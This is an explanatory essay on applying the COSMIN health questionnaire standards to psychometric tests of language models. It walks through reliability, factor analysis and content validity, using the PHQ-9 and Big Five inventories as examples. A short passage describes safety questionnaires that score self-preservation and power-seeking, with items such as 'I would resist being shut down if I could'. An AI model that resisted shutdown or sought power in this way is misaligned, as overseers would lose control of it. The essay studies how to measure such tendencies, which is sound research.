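# Applying COSMIN health measurement standards to questionnaires about language model values

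## The COSMIN standards and the questionnaires given to language models

COSMIN, short for Consensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement Instruments, is a health research initiative that defines the qualities of a good questionnaire and sets out how to grade them. Clinicians and trial designers use its standards to decide whether a score for fatigue, pain or depression measures what it is meant to measure. AI developers and academic researchers now give questionnaires to language models too, to measure their values, personality or propensities (tendencies to act in certain ways, as distinct from abilities). As in health research, the score may not reflect the attribute, which psychologists call a construct. Nobody can observe constructs such as depression, benevolence or risk-seeking directly, so people ask questions instead.

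### Why health research needed common standards

The COSMIN steering committee formed in 2005. *The COnsensus-based Standards for the selection of health Measurement INstruments (COSMIN)* (Mokkink, Prinsen and colleagues, 2016) recounts that health researchers at the time had many instruments (questionnaires, scales or tasks that yield a score) but no agreed terms for judging them. There are still too many instruments. *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0* (Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee, 2024) cites a review that found 116 questionnaires for quality of life in people with diabetes. Of these, 54 were specific to the disease, and only 27% of those 54 had adequate content. Researchers cannot pool results from trials that use different questionnaires for the same construct. A trial with a bad questionnaire exposes its patients to burdens and risks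 while producing little or no knowledge.

Inconsistent terminology also caused problems. *The COSMIN study reached international consensus on taxonomy, terminology, and definitions* (Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues, 2010) lists reproducibility, repeatability, agreement, precision and stability as names used for reliability, while "agreement" was also used for measurement error. Responsiveness could mean the ability to detect clinically important change or the ability to detect change in the construct. One research group computed a statistic for each meaning on the same data, and whether the questionnaire was passable or useless depended on which meaning was used. The effect size was 0.39, which counts as moderate, but the area under the curve was 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

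COSMIN's remedy was a Delphi study, in which experts answer several written rounds of questions and see the group's earlier answers and arguments before each new round. The steering committee invited 91 experts in psychology, epidemiology, statistics and clinical medicine, of whom 57 agreed and 43 took part. The study ran for four rounds. A proposal passed when at least 67% of the panel agreed or strongly agreed with it. The steering committee, whose members did not sit on the panel, decided when the panel stayed split.

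The details of the voting suggest that the definitions are partly conventions. In the second round, 71% accepted that reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same results on separate administrations. The committee then noticed that the preferred statistics for reliability instead measure how well a measure tells patients apart. It proposed another definition, which narrowly passed with 70% after the committee had explained the word "true". The term "structural validity" never passed. In one round 55% preferred "factorial validity", in the next 56% preferred "structural validity", and the committee made the final choice. The panel also declined to follow the prominent psychologists who call every kind of validity construct validity, because the different kinds need different study designs. Mokkink and colleagues acknowledge that agreement in a Delphi study does not show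 that the panel found the correct answer, or that one exists.

### Nine properties and one depression questionnaire

The panel's list currently contains nine measurement properties. The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) is a convenient example because researchers have tested it for nearly all of them. It lists nine symptoms of depression, such as "little interest or pleasure in doing things", and asks how often each has bothered the respondent over the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals range from 0 to 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested it on 6,000 patients in 15 clinics.

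A questionnaire has content validity if its items are relevant to the construct, leave out nothing important, and mean to respondents what the writers intended. The PHQ-9 takes its items straight from the nine criteria for depression in the American diagnostic manual, so it covers the construct. The items are less clearly relevant for some patients, such as people with a spinal cord injury, who may sleep badly or move slowly because of the injury. Lu, Dun and colleagues (2026) therefore rated the relevance of the PHQ-9's items as mixed for this population when they applied the current COSMIN rules to 27 versions of depression scales in *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures for Depressive Symptoms in Adults with Spinal Cord Injury*.

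Structural validity concerns how the answers group. For the PHQ-9 total to measure one thing, the nine items should all reflect a single underlying variable, in which case the scale is unidimensional. Factor analysis tests this by finding a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, that would account for the correlations among the items. It gives each item a loading, which measures how closely the item follows a factor. Exploratory factor analysis derives the factors from the data, while confirmatory factor analysis tests how well a predicted grouping fits. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the predicted model with one in which no items correlate, and its best value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and the standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the average gap between the observed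 correlations and those the model implies. Lower values of RMSEA and SRMR are better.

All of this assumes a reflective model. *COSMIN Risk of Bias checklist for systematic reviews of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures* (Mokkink, de Vet and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a model in which the items reflect the construct. For example, low mood and loss of interest correlate because depression produces both. In a formative model, the items together make up the construct. A stress score, for instance, can be made up of events such as a divorce and a house move, and there is no reason to expect these to correlate. For formative scales, the 2024 guideline drops structural validity and internal consistency and gives more weight to content validity.

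Internal consistency is how strongly the items of one scale go together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which for a scale of *k* items is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item *i* and $\sigma_T^2$ the variance of the total score. When items rise and fall together, the total varies far more than the separate items would suggest, and alpha approaches 1. Kroenke and colleagues found alphas of 0.89 and 0.86 for the PHQ-9, and *Charting the course of depression care*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies, arrives at 0.86. The trap is that alpha also climbs with the number of items. Forty items of equal variance with an average correlation of only 0.1 already give about 0.82, and such a scale could easily contain several unrelated constructs. Very high values are suspect for a different reason: as Swan, Speyer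 and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring what matters in healthcare*, point out, some of the items may be asking the same thing twice.

An instrument has measurement invariance if it works the same way in different groups. COSMIN lists this property together with the older term cross-cultural validity. Two people with the same level of depression should answer an item the same way regardless of their age, sex or language. If they do not, the item shows differential item functioning, and a gap between group averages may come from the item's wording rather than a difference in depression.

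Reliability is the share of score variation that reflects real differences between respondents:

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

A "true" score here is only the average a respondent would get over an infinite number of administrations, so it can be consistently wrong. Researchers estimate *R* with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for numerical scores, or with kappa, an index of agreement beyond chance, for categories. Because *R* is a share, it depends on the sample. If every patient in a study were equally depressed, *R* would be near zero even if their answers barely changed between Monday and Friday. In the 2001 validation, the correlation between the form patients filled in at the clinic and a telephone interview within 48 hours was 0.84. That figure reflects the change of method and the presence of an interviewer as well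 as the passage of time. The meta-analysis gives 0.82 for test–retest studies.

Measurement error expresses the same unsteadiness in scale points. With a standard deviation *SD* and a reliability *R*, the standard error of measurement is $SEM = SD\sqrt{1-R}$. The smallest detectable change is $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times SEM$. A single respondent's score must shift by this much for us to be 95% confident that the shift exceeds noise. *Responsiveness of PROMIS and Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) Depression Scales* (Kroenke, Stump and colleagues, 2021) reports a standard deviation of 5.0 points among 240 patients with chronic pain. With a reliability of 0.82, the standard error is 2.1 points and the smallest detectable change is 5.9. Britain's NHS uses a threshold of six points in its talking-therapy programme, though *Minimal detectable change of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* notes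 that nobody had published an analysis to support it.

COSMIN compares this quantity with the minimal important change, the smallest change that matters to patients. In *How much change is enough?*, a study of 400 patients in UK primary care, patients became more likely to report an improvement once their PHQ-9 score had fallen by 1.7 points. The two figures come from different groups of patients, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide. A three-point drop may well matter to a patient and still be indistinguishable from noise.

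Criterion validity is agreement with a gold standard, where one exists. An interview with a mental health professional can serve as one for the PHQ-9, at least for diagnosis. Professionals interviewed 580 patients without seeing their questionnaires. When PHQ-9 scores were compared with the interview diagnoses, the area under the curve was 0.95, so a randomly chosen patient with major depression would outscore a randomly chosen patient without it about 95% of the time. Lu and colleagues accept such an interview as a gold standard for whether someone has the disorder, but not for how severe the symptoms are.

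Most constructs have no gold standard, so researchers rely instead on construct validity, which tests hypotheses about how scores should relate to other measures or differ between groups. For example, a depression score should correlate more strongly with general mental health than with physical pain. PHQ-9 scores do, with correlations of 0.73 with a mental health scale and 0.33 with bodily pain, ignoring sign. Scores should also differ between groups with different levels of depression, and PHQ-9 scores averaged 17.1 points in patients with major depression and 3.3 in patients without a depressive disorder. Under COSMIN, researchers should state such hypotheses before seeing the data, because hypotheses chosen afterward can be made to explain almost any result.

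Responsiveness is the validity of a change in score, or whether the score changes when the construct does. In a trial with back-pain patients, Kroenke and colleagues grouped people by how their own mood ratings had changed. PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of 3.6 points among those whose mood had improved and 1.1 among those whose mood had stayed the same, and rose by 0.7 among those who felt worse. Among stroke survivors who felt worse, scores rose by only 0.3. The depression scales in these trials generally detected improvement better than decline.

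### Criteria, ratings and certainty

The 2024 guideline turns these definitions into pass marks.

| Property | Sufficient if | Indeterminate if |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Items are relevant, no key concept is missing, and respondents understand the wording as intended | Too little information |
| Structural validity | Confirmatory analysis: CFI above 0.95, or RMSEA below 0.06, or SRMR below 0.08. Exploratory analysis: every item loads at least 0.30 on its factor, at most 10% of items load that strongly on several, and the factors fit the theory | Too little information |
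| Internal consistency | Alpha at least 0.70, with at least low-quality evidence that the scale is unidimensional | No adequate evidence of unidimensionality, or evidence against it |
| Measurement invariance | No important differences between groups in a multi-group factor analysis, or no important differential item functioning | Too little information |
| Reliability | ICC, kappa or correlation at least 0.70 | Too little information |
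| Measurement error | Smallest detectable change below the minimal important change | Minimal important change unknown, or too little information |
| Criterion validity | Correlation with the gold standard, or area under the curve, at least 0.70 | Too little information |
| Construct validity | At least 75% of results agree with hypotheses fixed beforehand | No relevant results |
| Responsiveness | At least 75% of results agree with hypotheses fixed beforehand, or area under the curve at least 0.70 | No relevant results |

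A result is rated "insufficient" if it includes the necessary information but does not meet the criterion. Some of the criteria are odd. The fit indices are joined by "or", so a factor model with a poor CFI passes if its SRMR is good. Construct validity is rated "insufficient" when at least 75% of results contradict the hypotheses, so a study that confirms half of them is rated neither sufficient nor insufficient. Version 2.0 also says that its three authors relied mainly on discussions among themselves because they lacked empirical evidence and resources. The cut-offs are best read as conventions that make reviewers consistent with one another.

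In adults with spinal cord injury, Lu and colleagues found ten main analyses of the PHQ-9's structure, of which eight failed the COSMIN criteria. Some pointed to one factor and some to two, usually with inadequate fit. The alphas were generally 0.80 or higher, above the pass mark, but the reviewers still rated internal consistency "indeterminate" because alpha has no clear interpretation when the scale may contain more than one construct. For other patients, *Factorial invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire and Generalized Anxiety Disorder Questionnaire* cites several factor analyses that support a single dimension. A COSMIN rating therefore applies to a questionnaire in a particular population, and extending it to another population requires new evidence.

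It also belongs to a particular version. Under the guideline, each translation, short form, set of response options, scoring rule, mode of administration and subscale counts as a separate instrument. Mokkink and colleagues separate versions because a long form may cover the construct fully while its short form leaves out relevant items.

Reviewers assess the measurement properties in a fixed order. They start with content validity because a scale with the wrong items can give stable scores for the wrong construct, and later statistics may not expose the error. Even when nobody has published a study of content validity, reviewers assess it from how the questionnaire was developed and from their own reading of the items. If strong evidence shows that the content is inadequate, they may stop there. Structural validity comes next, before internal consistency, because alpha assumes a single dimension.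 Reviewers then assess measurement invariance, reliability, measurement error, criterion validity, construct validity and responsiveness.

Reviewers judge each study as well as the instrument, because a bad study can make a good questionnaire look poor or a poor one look good. COSMIN's risk-of-bias checklist has a box of standards for each property, on matters such as the interval between test and retest, and each standard gets one of four ratings from "very good" to "inadequate". The lowest rating in the box becomes the study's rating, under a rule called "worst score counts". The rule is severe. Of 130 results that Lu and colleagues examined, 43 were rated inadequate and 40 doubtful. The checklist also has measurement problems. Mokkink and colleagues reported in 2016 that when its developers tested agreement between raters on the original version, only 6% of items reached a kappa above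 0.75, though percentage agreement was adequate on 80% of items. The developers recommend training raters, using two independent raters and discussing differences.

The last step grades how certain the evidence on each property is. The evidence starts as high quality and drops to moderate, low or very low when the studies carry a risk of bias, have inconsistent results, cover the wrong population, or are too small. COSMIN leaves out publication bias, a standard item in reviews of treatments, because no register exists that would reveal unpublished studies of questionnaires. Reviewers recommend an instrument only when high-quality evidence supports every relevant property, and advise against it when high-quality evidence shows that at least one is insufficient. All other instruments get no recommendation, and most fall into this group. None of the 27 versions in the spinal-cord review received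 a recommendation, and for the PHQ-9, the reviewers advised against reading the total score as a measure of a single dimension of severity.

COSMIN also publishes a reporting guideline, because its standards are hard to apply to studies that omit the details. The current version, *COSMIN reporting guideline for studies on measurement properties of patient-reported outcome measures* (Gagnier, de Arruda and colleagues, 2025), replaces one from 2021 and has 31 general items and 37 for specific measurement properties.

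### The questionnaires put to models

A model receives a questionnaire item as text, usually with the permitted answers. Researchers score either the answer the model writes or the probability it assigns to each option. When the items concern the model itself, its answers are self-reports, like a patient's answers to a health questionnaire. Many of the items come from psychology and survey research with little or no change.

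Personality inventories usually measure the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One extraversion item is "I am the life of the party", and respondents rate how accurately it describes them. This item is forward-keyed because agreement indicates more of the construct, in this case extraversion. "I don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed because agreement indicates less of it, so scorers reverse the answer before adding it to the total. Test designers mix the two types partly to catch response sets, which are ways of answering that do not depend on the construct. A respondent who agrees strongly with both statements is probably agreeing regardless of what the items say.

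Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person in a sentence or two ("It's very important to him to help the people around him") and asks how similar the respondent is to that person. The example belongs to benevolence, one of the ten basic values in Schwartz's original theory. The theory also predicts which values should go together and which should conflict, so the questionnaire is unusually easy to test with a confirmatory analysis. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks for agreement with statements such as "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue", and for ratings of how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong. Its subscales cover moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty.

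Much of the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey, consists of stand-alone questions, such as whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. Structural validity and internal consistency apply only when a researcher combines answers to several questions into an index.

Under the rule about versions, a Big Five inventory counts as five instruments, one for each trait, even with its original wording. Replacing its five-point scale with yes-or-no answers, or scoring it from answer probabilities, creates new versions whose measurement properties need their own evidence.

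Other questionnaires are meant to measure propensities relevant to AI safety. The best-known collection, which Anthropic released in 2022, consists largely of yes/no items that a language model wrote. In a typical item, the model being tested reads a statement like "I would resist being shut down if I could" and answers whether it would make that statement. The score is the share of answers, across hundreds of statements, that match a propensity such as a wish for power or self-preservation. Half of the statements may be worded so that "no" is the matching answer, which amounts to reverse-keying.

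Forced-choice items remove the option of agreeing with everything. The respondent has to pick one of two alternatives: 50 dollars for certain, or an even chance of 120 dollars. Many choices of this kind give a score for risk-seeking. With a larger set of outcomes, researchers can fit a model in which the probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference between two hidden utilities, for instance

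$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

and then read off a ranking of what the respondent prefers. The format has a cost. If an item makes the respondent choose between benevolence and achievement, a point for one is a point lost for the other, so the two scores correlate negatively whatever the respondent is like, and ordinary alphas and factor analyses become hard to interpret.

Some researchers have also written new inventories for models because they think items about parties and childhood friends make little sense for software. The new items describe situations that models encounter. For example, an item might read "When a user's request conflicts with my instructions, I tell the user so", with a five-point agreement scale. These inventories are more likely to have relevant content, but they lack the history of use with human respondents that established questionnaires have.

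Developers use the scores to compare a new model with its predecessor, to see whether a round of training has shifted a tendency, and to fill in parts of the safety documentation for a release. Academic researchers use them to describe which human populations a model's opinions resemble, to check whether a model has taken on a persona (a character it was told to adopt, or the one it shows by default), and to judge whether models could answer surveys in place of people.

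These uses require different measurement properties. Mokkink and colleagues wrote in 2010 that a questionnaire used only to tell respondents apart needs reliability and validity, while one used to track change also needs responsiveness. Ranking five models by agreeableness requires only telling them apart. Measuring a model before and after training means tracking change, and the developer also has to know how many points the score varies when the model has not changed. Comparing a model's averages with those of Dutch or Nigerian survey respondents presupposes measurement invariance. A developer who treats a high self-preservation score as a warning about what the model will do once it has tools and a job to finish is assuming that its answers predict its behavior, which they may not do even if the questionnaire gives perfectly stable scores.

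## Who counts as the respondent: arguments about transferring the standards

COSMIN's statistics assume that people fill in the questionnaire. If a hundred patients each return a form, reliability and factor analysis both work with the differences between those patients. Language models have no obvious counterpart to a patient. In *Position*, a paper arguing against the use of human tests on AI, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) find no consensus among researchers on what the counterpart should be. Some count each model as one individual. Others compare the spread of a single model's answers with the spread in a human population, or tell a model to play many personas and count each persona as a respondent. One could also count each run of a model through the questionnaire as a separate answer sheet.

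### One questionnaire, three reliabilities

The choice of respondent can decide whether a questionnaire passes. Suppose a questionnaire scores benevolence from 1 to 5, and repeated runs of the same model in the same role always differ with a variance of 0.1. If researchers test many models whose average scores have a variance of 0.3, reliability is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, just above COSMIN's pass mark of 0.70. If they give the same questionnaire to one model with personas ranging from saint to swindler, the averages might have a variance of 0.9, and reliability rises to 0.90. If they use one model without personas and count every run as a respondent, all the respondents have the same true score, so the true variance and the reliability are both zero.

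Factor analysis also changes its meaning when models are the respondents. A factor is then something on which models differ, and finding one requires many models. *Assessment and manipulation of latent constructs in pre-trained language models* (2024) used 88. It turned the PHQ-9 and two other questionnaires, on anxiety and on the sense that life is coherent, into 1,408 prompts. Alpha was 0.71 for anxiety and 0.92 for the PHQ-9, which is higher than the 0.86 typical of people. Under COSMIN, these figures would be acceptable only with evidence that each scale has a single dimension. As a rule of thumb, *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures* (Prinsen, Mokkink and colleagues, 2018) lowers the certainty of evidence by one level for samples of 50 to 100 and by two levels below 50. The effective sample may be smaller than 88, because models are often related.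 Sühr and colleagues point out that many of the about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from very few pretrained ones.

When personas are the respondents, the factors describe how a model portrays differences between people. A model that has learned that talkative people tend to like parties will give correlated answers to extraversion items across its personas. The analysis may then recover the human factor structure but reveal nothing about the character the model shows by default. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes a related problem, in which a loose prompt leaves the model to respond to accidental features of the text, while a tight one mostly measures whether the model follows instructions.

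Runs of a single model make the worst respondents. If each item goes into a fresh conversation, one answer has no influence on the next, so answers to different items correlate only by chance and factor analysis has no meaningful correlations to explain. If all the items share a conversation, the answers do correlate, but partly because earlier answers constrain later ones. If researchers set the temperature (the parameter that controls how random the output is) to zero, the runs are nearly identical, which leaves hardly any variance to analyze. Lin also warns that treating runs of one model as independent respondents inflates statistical significance. It makes more sense to treat them as repeated measurements of one respondent. Runs still matter for safety, since a developer may care a great deal about a dangerous answer that appears once in a thousand runs, but that frequency describes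 the model rather than any individual run.

Lin concludes that models are neither individual participants nor true populations. That seems right, but researchers can still choose a respondent to suit their purpose. A developer comparing releases should treat each model as a respondent, and someone checking how well a model plays characters should treat each persona as one. Each choice defines a different population, so the questionnaire needs a separate COSMIN rating for each.

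### Should models take human tests at all?

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI and develop new tests for it. They compare a model's personality score to the reading from a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Test designers select and score items using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and the same items may relate to the trait differently in models. Models may also not have the trait at all. Psychologists define personality by differences in how people think, feel and behave, and it is unclear whether models do anything that should be called thinking or feeling.

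They also argue that almost no result of the usual study would count against a model having a personality. On a five-point Big Five inventory, average human trait scores ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample, fairly close to the midpoint of 3. A model that gives the same answer to every item also scores 3 on a trait if half its items are reverse-keyed. So a "human-like" average is very weak evidence of a human-like trait, and researchers can explain away an unusual average as an unusual personality.

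This is a good argument against reading human traits into a model's score, but a weaker one for a ban on giving models human tests. Sühr and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that models lack personality. They propose checking whether the human theory explains models' answers as well as it explains people's, which requires giving models the human test. They would also accept the human interpretation if researchers validated the test again on models, so in practice they are asking for evidence. Their preferred alternative, AI-specific tests, has some of the same problems. Designers of these tests also have to define the population of models and decide how to sample it, and Sühr and colleagues list both as open questions. *Machine Psychology* (2023) is more open to psychological methods and proposes using them to investigate models' increasingly complex behavior.

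In *Is machine psychology here?*, Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024) take a position between the two, accepting human tests once they meet certain requirements. This is the closest of the positions to COSMIN's approach. However, a model can meet a requirement trivially. Löhn and colleagues note that a temperature of zero can give near-perfect test–retest reliability while capturing only fragments of the model's behavior. A requirement such as "reliability of at least 0.70" therefore needs to specify who the respondents are and what varies between administrations.

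Lin argues that the evidence researchers need depends on what they claim. A researcher who uses a model to sort texts into categories needs little more than an accuracy check. One who uses it to simulate people has to show that its answers and its reactions to experiments statistically match theirs. To claim that the model itself has a psychological attribute, researchers need evidence about the test's content, its structure and its relations with other measures. To claim that the model works the way a mind does, they need evidence about mechanisms as well. The same answer, such as agreement with "I am anxious", can be used for any of these purposes. In a safety evaluation, "the model seeks power" is a more ambitious claim than "the model endorsed 80% of the power-seeking statements under this prompt", so it needs more evidence.

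This is sensible, but the framework does not include pass marks, so two reviewers who accept it could still disagree about whether a study has done enough. COSMIN has pass marks, but they are no higher for more ambitious claims. Lin and COSMIN also recommend different orders of work. Lin wants reliability first because it limits validity. A test with a reliability of 0.40 cannot correlate above √0.40 ≈ 0.63 with any other measure. COSMIN begins with content validity. COSMIN's order seems better for models, because a developer can easily produce stable answers by removing randomness.

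Statistical evidence could not meet some of Lin's requirements. Lin holds that anxiety presupposes a body and a persistent self, so no pattern of answers would show that a model has it. Lin suggests studying computational analogues instead, such as a tendency toward hesitant and negative language. But studying an analogue changes the construct, and under COSMIN a new construct needs its own evidence of content validity.

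### What it would mean for a test to be valid

The disagreement is partly about what validity is. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three philosophical accounts. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. On Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score. On Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's nomological account, a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations with other constructs and with observations, and researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores show those relations.

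Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for models. The causal account requires proof that something like reasoning exists inside a model, and research on models' internals has so far mostly identified narrower mechanisms, such as those for addition. The inferential account avoids this problem but offers little help in working out what a term like "reasoning" means. A nomological network helps by specifying how reasoning should relate to other abilities. In one established theory of human abilities, reasoning should correlate with working memory, and according to other research it should be independent of emotional intelligence. If a model does very well on reasoning and badly on working memory, as some studies suggest, then either the test is poor or the theory does not fit models, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first.

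The paper is about tests of ability, but the argument extends to values, where Schwartz's theory could supply the network. COSMIN already assesses construct validity this way, by comparing scores with relations predicted in advance. However, correlated tests may share a cause unrelated to the construct. Sühr and colleagues give the example of "intelligence" benchmarks that agree because they all track how much computation went into training. Two values questionnaires could likewise agree because both pick up a habit of saying yes. Freiesleben also argues that rich networks are easier to build for models than for people because one model can take any number of tests. But correlations also need many respondents, and giving the same twenty models another fifty questionnaires doesn't add any.

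### Are a model's values reflective or formative?

COSMIN's reflective model, in which the construct produces the answers, is closer to the causal account. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* (Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues, 2010) offers a thought test for this model: if the construct changed, would one expect all the item scores to change? If not, the scale is probably formative, and so exempt from the standards for structural validity and internal consistency. According to the 2024 guideline, social and behavioral outcomes are likely to be formative more often than health outcomes, so this exemption could matter for language models.

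"A model's values" could be a reflective or a formative construct, depending on what the score is meant to represent. The Big Five inventories and Schwartz's questionnaire are reflective, because in their theories the answers are signs of an underlying trait or value. A set of several hundred statements about self-preservation is also reflective if its designers regard the statements as interchangeable signs of one propensity. But a safety index that adds up self-preservation, flattery and willingness to deceive is formative. It would still be a useful summary of what can go wrong even if a model lied readily but had no objection to being shut down.

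A scale that is reflective for people could also be formative for models. Perhaps training can make a model more generous toward strangers without changing its loyalty to friends, in which case "benevolence" would be a convenient name for several separate habits. Mokkink and colleagues' test is a thought experiment for patients, but developers can run it on a model by training it on some of the behaviors a scale covers and checking whether its answers about the others change too. Sühr and colleagues count this ability to intervene directly among the advantages of studying machines.

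Researchers should say which type of scale they intend before they see the data, because otherwise they could excuse a bad factor analysis by calling the scale formative. A formative scale also needs a complete list of components and a justification for their weights. MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much as chemistry in a simple average. A safety index with 500 statements about power and 50 about deception would have the same flaw.

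### Translating the rest of COSMIN

Several other COSMIN concepts need a counterpart for models. The target population is the people a questionnaire was written for, and adapting a questionnaire to a new population takes more than changing a few words. Mokkink and colleagues give the example of a shoulder disability questionnaire that asks about pain when moving a hand toward the back of the head. Replacing "shoulder" with "wrist" would produce an item of doubtful relevance to wrist patients, and the questionnaire would still lack items about gripping keys or pens. An inventory that replaces "people" with "users" may likewise include items that are irrelevant to models and omit ones that are relevant. COSMIN reviewers also look for studies in which most of the sample comes from the population of interest, so decades of research on human respondents would contribute little to a rating for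 models. At best it would be indirect evidence, and Prinsen and colleagues lower the certainty of such evidence by one or two levels.

The recall period is the stretch of time an item covers, and COSMIN requires it to be appropriate. The PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, a period that has no meaning for a model that keeps no memory between conversations. Most values questionnaires avoid this problem because their items describe what someone is like in general.

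A retest should take place while the construct is stable, but late enough that respondents have forgotten their first answers. Both conditions are easier to meet with models. If nobody alters the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its dispositions stay fixed, and a new conversation removes any memory of the first test. However, companies can update a model without changing its name. Lin concludes that earlier evidence of reliability no longer applies after an update. A repeat under identical conditions also measures only the randomness of the output, so a useful retest has to vary something else, such as the wording.

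Minimal important change is harder to transfer to models. Mokkink and colleagues' panel agreed that patients should decide which change is important, but could not agree on how to calculate the threshold. A model has no comparable standing to say whether a two-point rise in its own risk-seeking matters. The people affected by its behavior do, so a reasonable substitute would be the smallest change in score that accompanies a change in behavior they care about. Nobody appears to have established such a threshold.

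COSMIN also treats patients as experts on whether items are relevant to them. Researchers can ask a model whether an item is relevant to it, but the reply comes from the system under test and may agree with whatever the question suggests. Mokkink and colleagues note that many missing answers can mean that an item is irrelevant or ambiguous. A model's refusals might be read the same way, although developers also train models to refuse to discuss certain topics.

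Researchers have already applied COSMIN to measures other than self-report. *COSMIN systematic review and meta-analysis of the measurement properties* applies it to a scale on which clinicians rate symptoms of schizophrenia. *Assessing Momentary Well-Being in People Living With Dementia* adapts it to ratings by observers, with most of the changes in content validity. *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* uses COSMIN for questionnaires about AI that people answer. No published study appears to apply COSMIN by name to questionnaires that language models answer. The ratings in the following sections are therefore new applications of its criteria, which the COSMIN initiative has not endorsed. They use each study's own choice of respondent and treat scales borrowed from psychology as reflective, as the theories behind those scales do.

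## Reviews of the items: content validity

Content validity comes first in a COSMIN review, and health researchers find it the hardest property to judge. Chambers, Lahuerta-Martín and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing content validity* that some review teams skip it because it takes too long, and that many questionnaire developers publish little or nothing about how they arrived at their items. Work on language models has the same gap, and some of the steps that would fill it require respondents who can explain what an item means to them.

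### How health researchers study content

The current method comes from *COSMIN methodology for evaluating the content validity of patient-reported outcome measures* (2018), for which Terwee, Prinsen and colleagues consulted 159 experts from 21 countries. Developers start by interviewing people who have the condition, and stop when further interviews bring up nothing new. They draft items from what people told them and then hold cognitive interviews, in which patients explain how they understand each item. Other researchers can later ask patients whether the items are relevant, complete and comprehensible. Professionals judge only relevance and completeness, because patients are the ones who must understand the wording. A study needs at least seven patients or seven professionals for the top rating on sample size.

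Reviewers then apply ten criteria, five about relevance, one about completeness and four about comprehension. One criterion is that at least 85% of the items refer to the construct. Reviewers also rate the items themselves, but if their ratings are the only evidence, the certainty of that evidence may be very low. The standards for studies are strict. Chambers and colleagues describe a fatigue scale that researchers adapted for people with spinal cord injury after consulting three patients and two physicians. The researchers dropped items such as "my muscles have felt weak", which seems sensible, but they did not explain how they had collected the feedback, so the study rates as inadequate.

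Much of the review of content validity still depends on judgment. For example, Terwee and colleagues ask whether "I have energy" belongs in a fatigue scale or measures vitality, which may be slightly different.

Expert review is the easiest step to transfer to models. *NICE* (2026), a test of social intelligence for models, used 12 evaluators who had not written any items and did not know how models had scored. They rated each item for clarity, fit with the construct and neutrality, and the developers revised any item that scored below 3.5 on any of these until it passed. Most developers do less than this, but the three ratings do not cover completeness, which is a property of the whole set of items.

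The interviews are harder to replace. Collections of real requests to models could stand in for the first interviews, because they show where a value or propensity might come up. For cognitive interviews, researchers can ask a model what an item measures, or tell it to answer as someone high or low on the construct would and see whether its answers change. But a model's answer about whether an item is relevant to it is weak evidence, for the reasons given in the previous section, so users and developers would have to judge relevance.

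### Parties, bodies and refusals

Whether "I like to go to parties" is relevant depends on the respondent. A persona of a 30-year-old teacher can like parties, but the character that a model shows by default does not go to any. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, defines a construct in models as a systematic pattern of responses and makes no claim about inner states. Under that definition, the item could still be relevant to the default character if agreeing with it correlated with, for example, chattier replies to users, but researchers would have to show this.

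Early studies got around the problem by telling the model to pretend. In *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), researchers told GPT-3.5 to act as though it were not an AI. One self-esteem item asks whether respondents have ever wished they were not male, or not female, so the researchers first had to ask the model what gender its character was. Its answer to the item therefore described a character created minutes earlier. At item 489 of the MMPI-2, a long clinical inventory, the model refused to go on pretending. The item was about drugs and alcohol, a topic on which the model had already answered other items. The researchers opened a new chat and skipped the item.

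If the model has to choose an option, items that don't apply to it can distort its score. Suppose a ten-item extraversion scale has three items about parties and strangers, and a model answers "very inaccurate" (1 out of 5) to these because it has no social life. If its other seven answers each score 4, its average is (3 × 1 + 7 × 4)/10 = 3.1. A reader would take this for middling extraversion, although the model is fairly extraverted on every item that applies to it.

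Refusals leave missing answers, which researchers handle in different ways. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) looked for typical refusal phrases in answers that picked no option, and reported a refusal rate. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) treats any answer without an option letter as unparseable. The choice can change a score a lot. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 statements about self-preservation and gives the self-preserving answer to 12 of the other 60. Its score is 20% if the researchers drop the refusals and 12% if they count them as harmless. If the model would have given the self-preserving answer to all 40 had it not refused, its score would be 52%.

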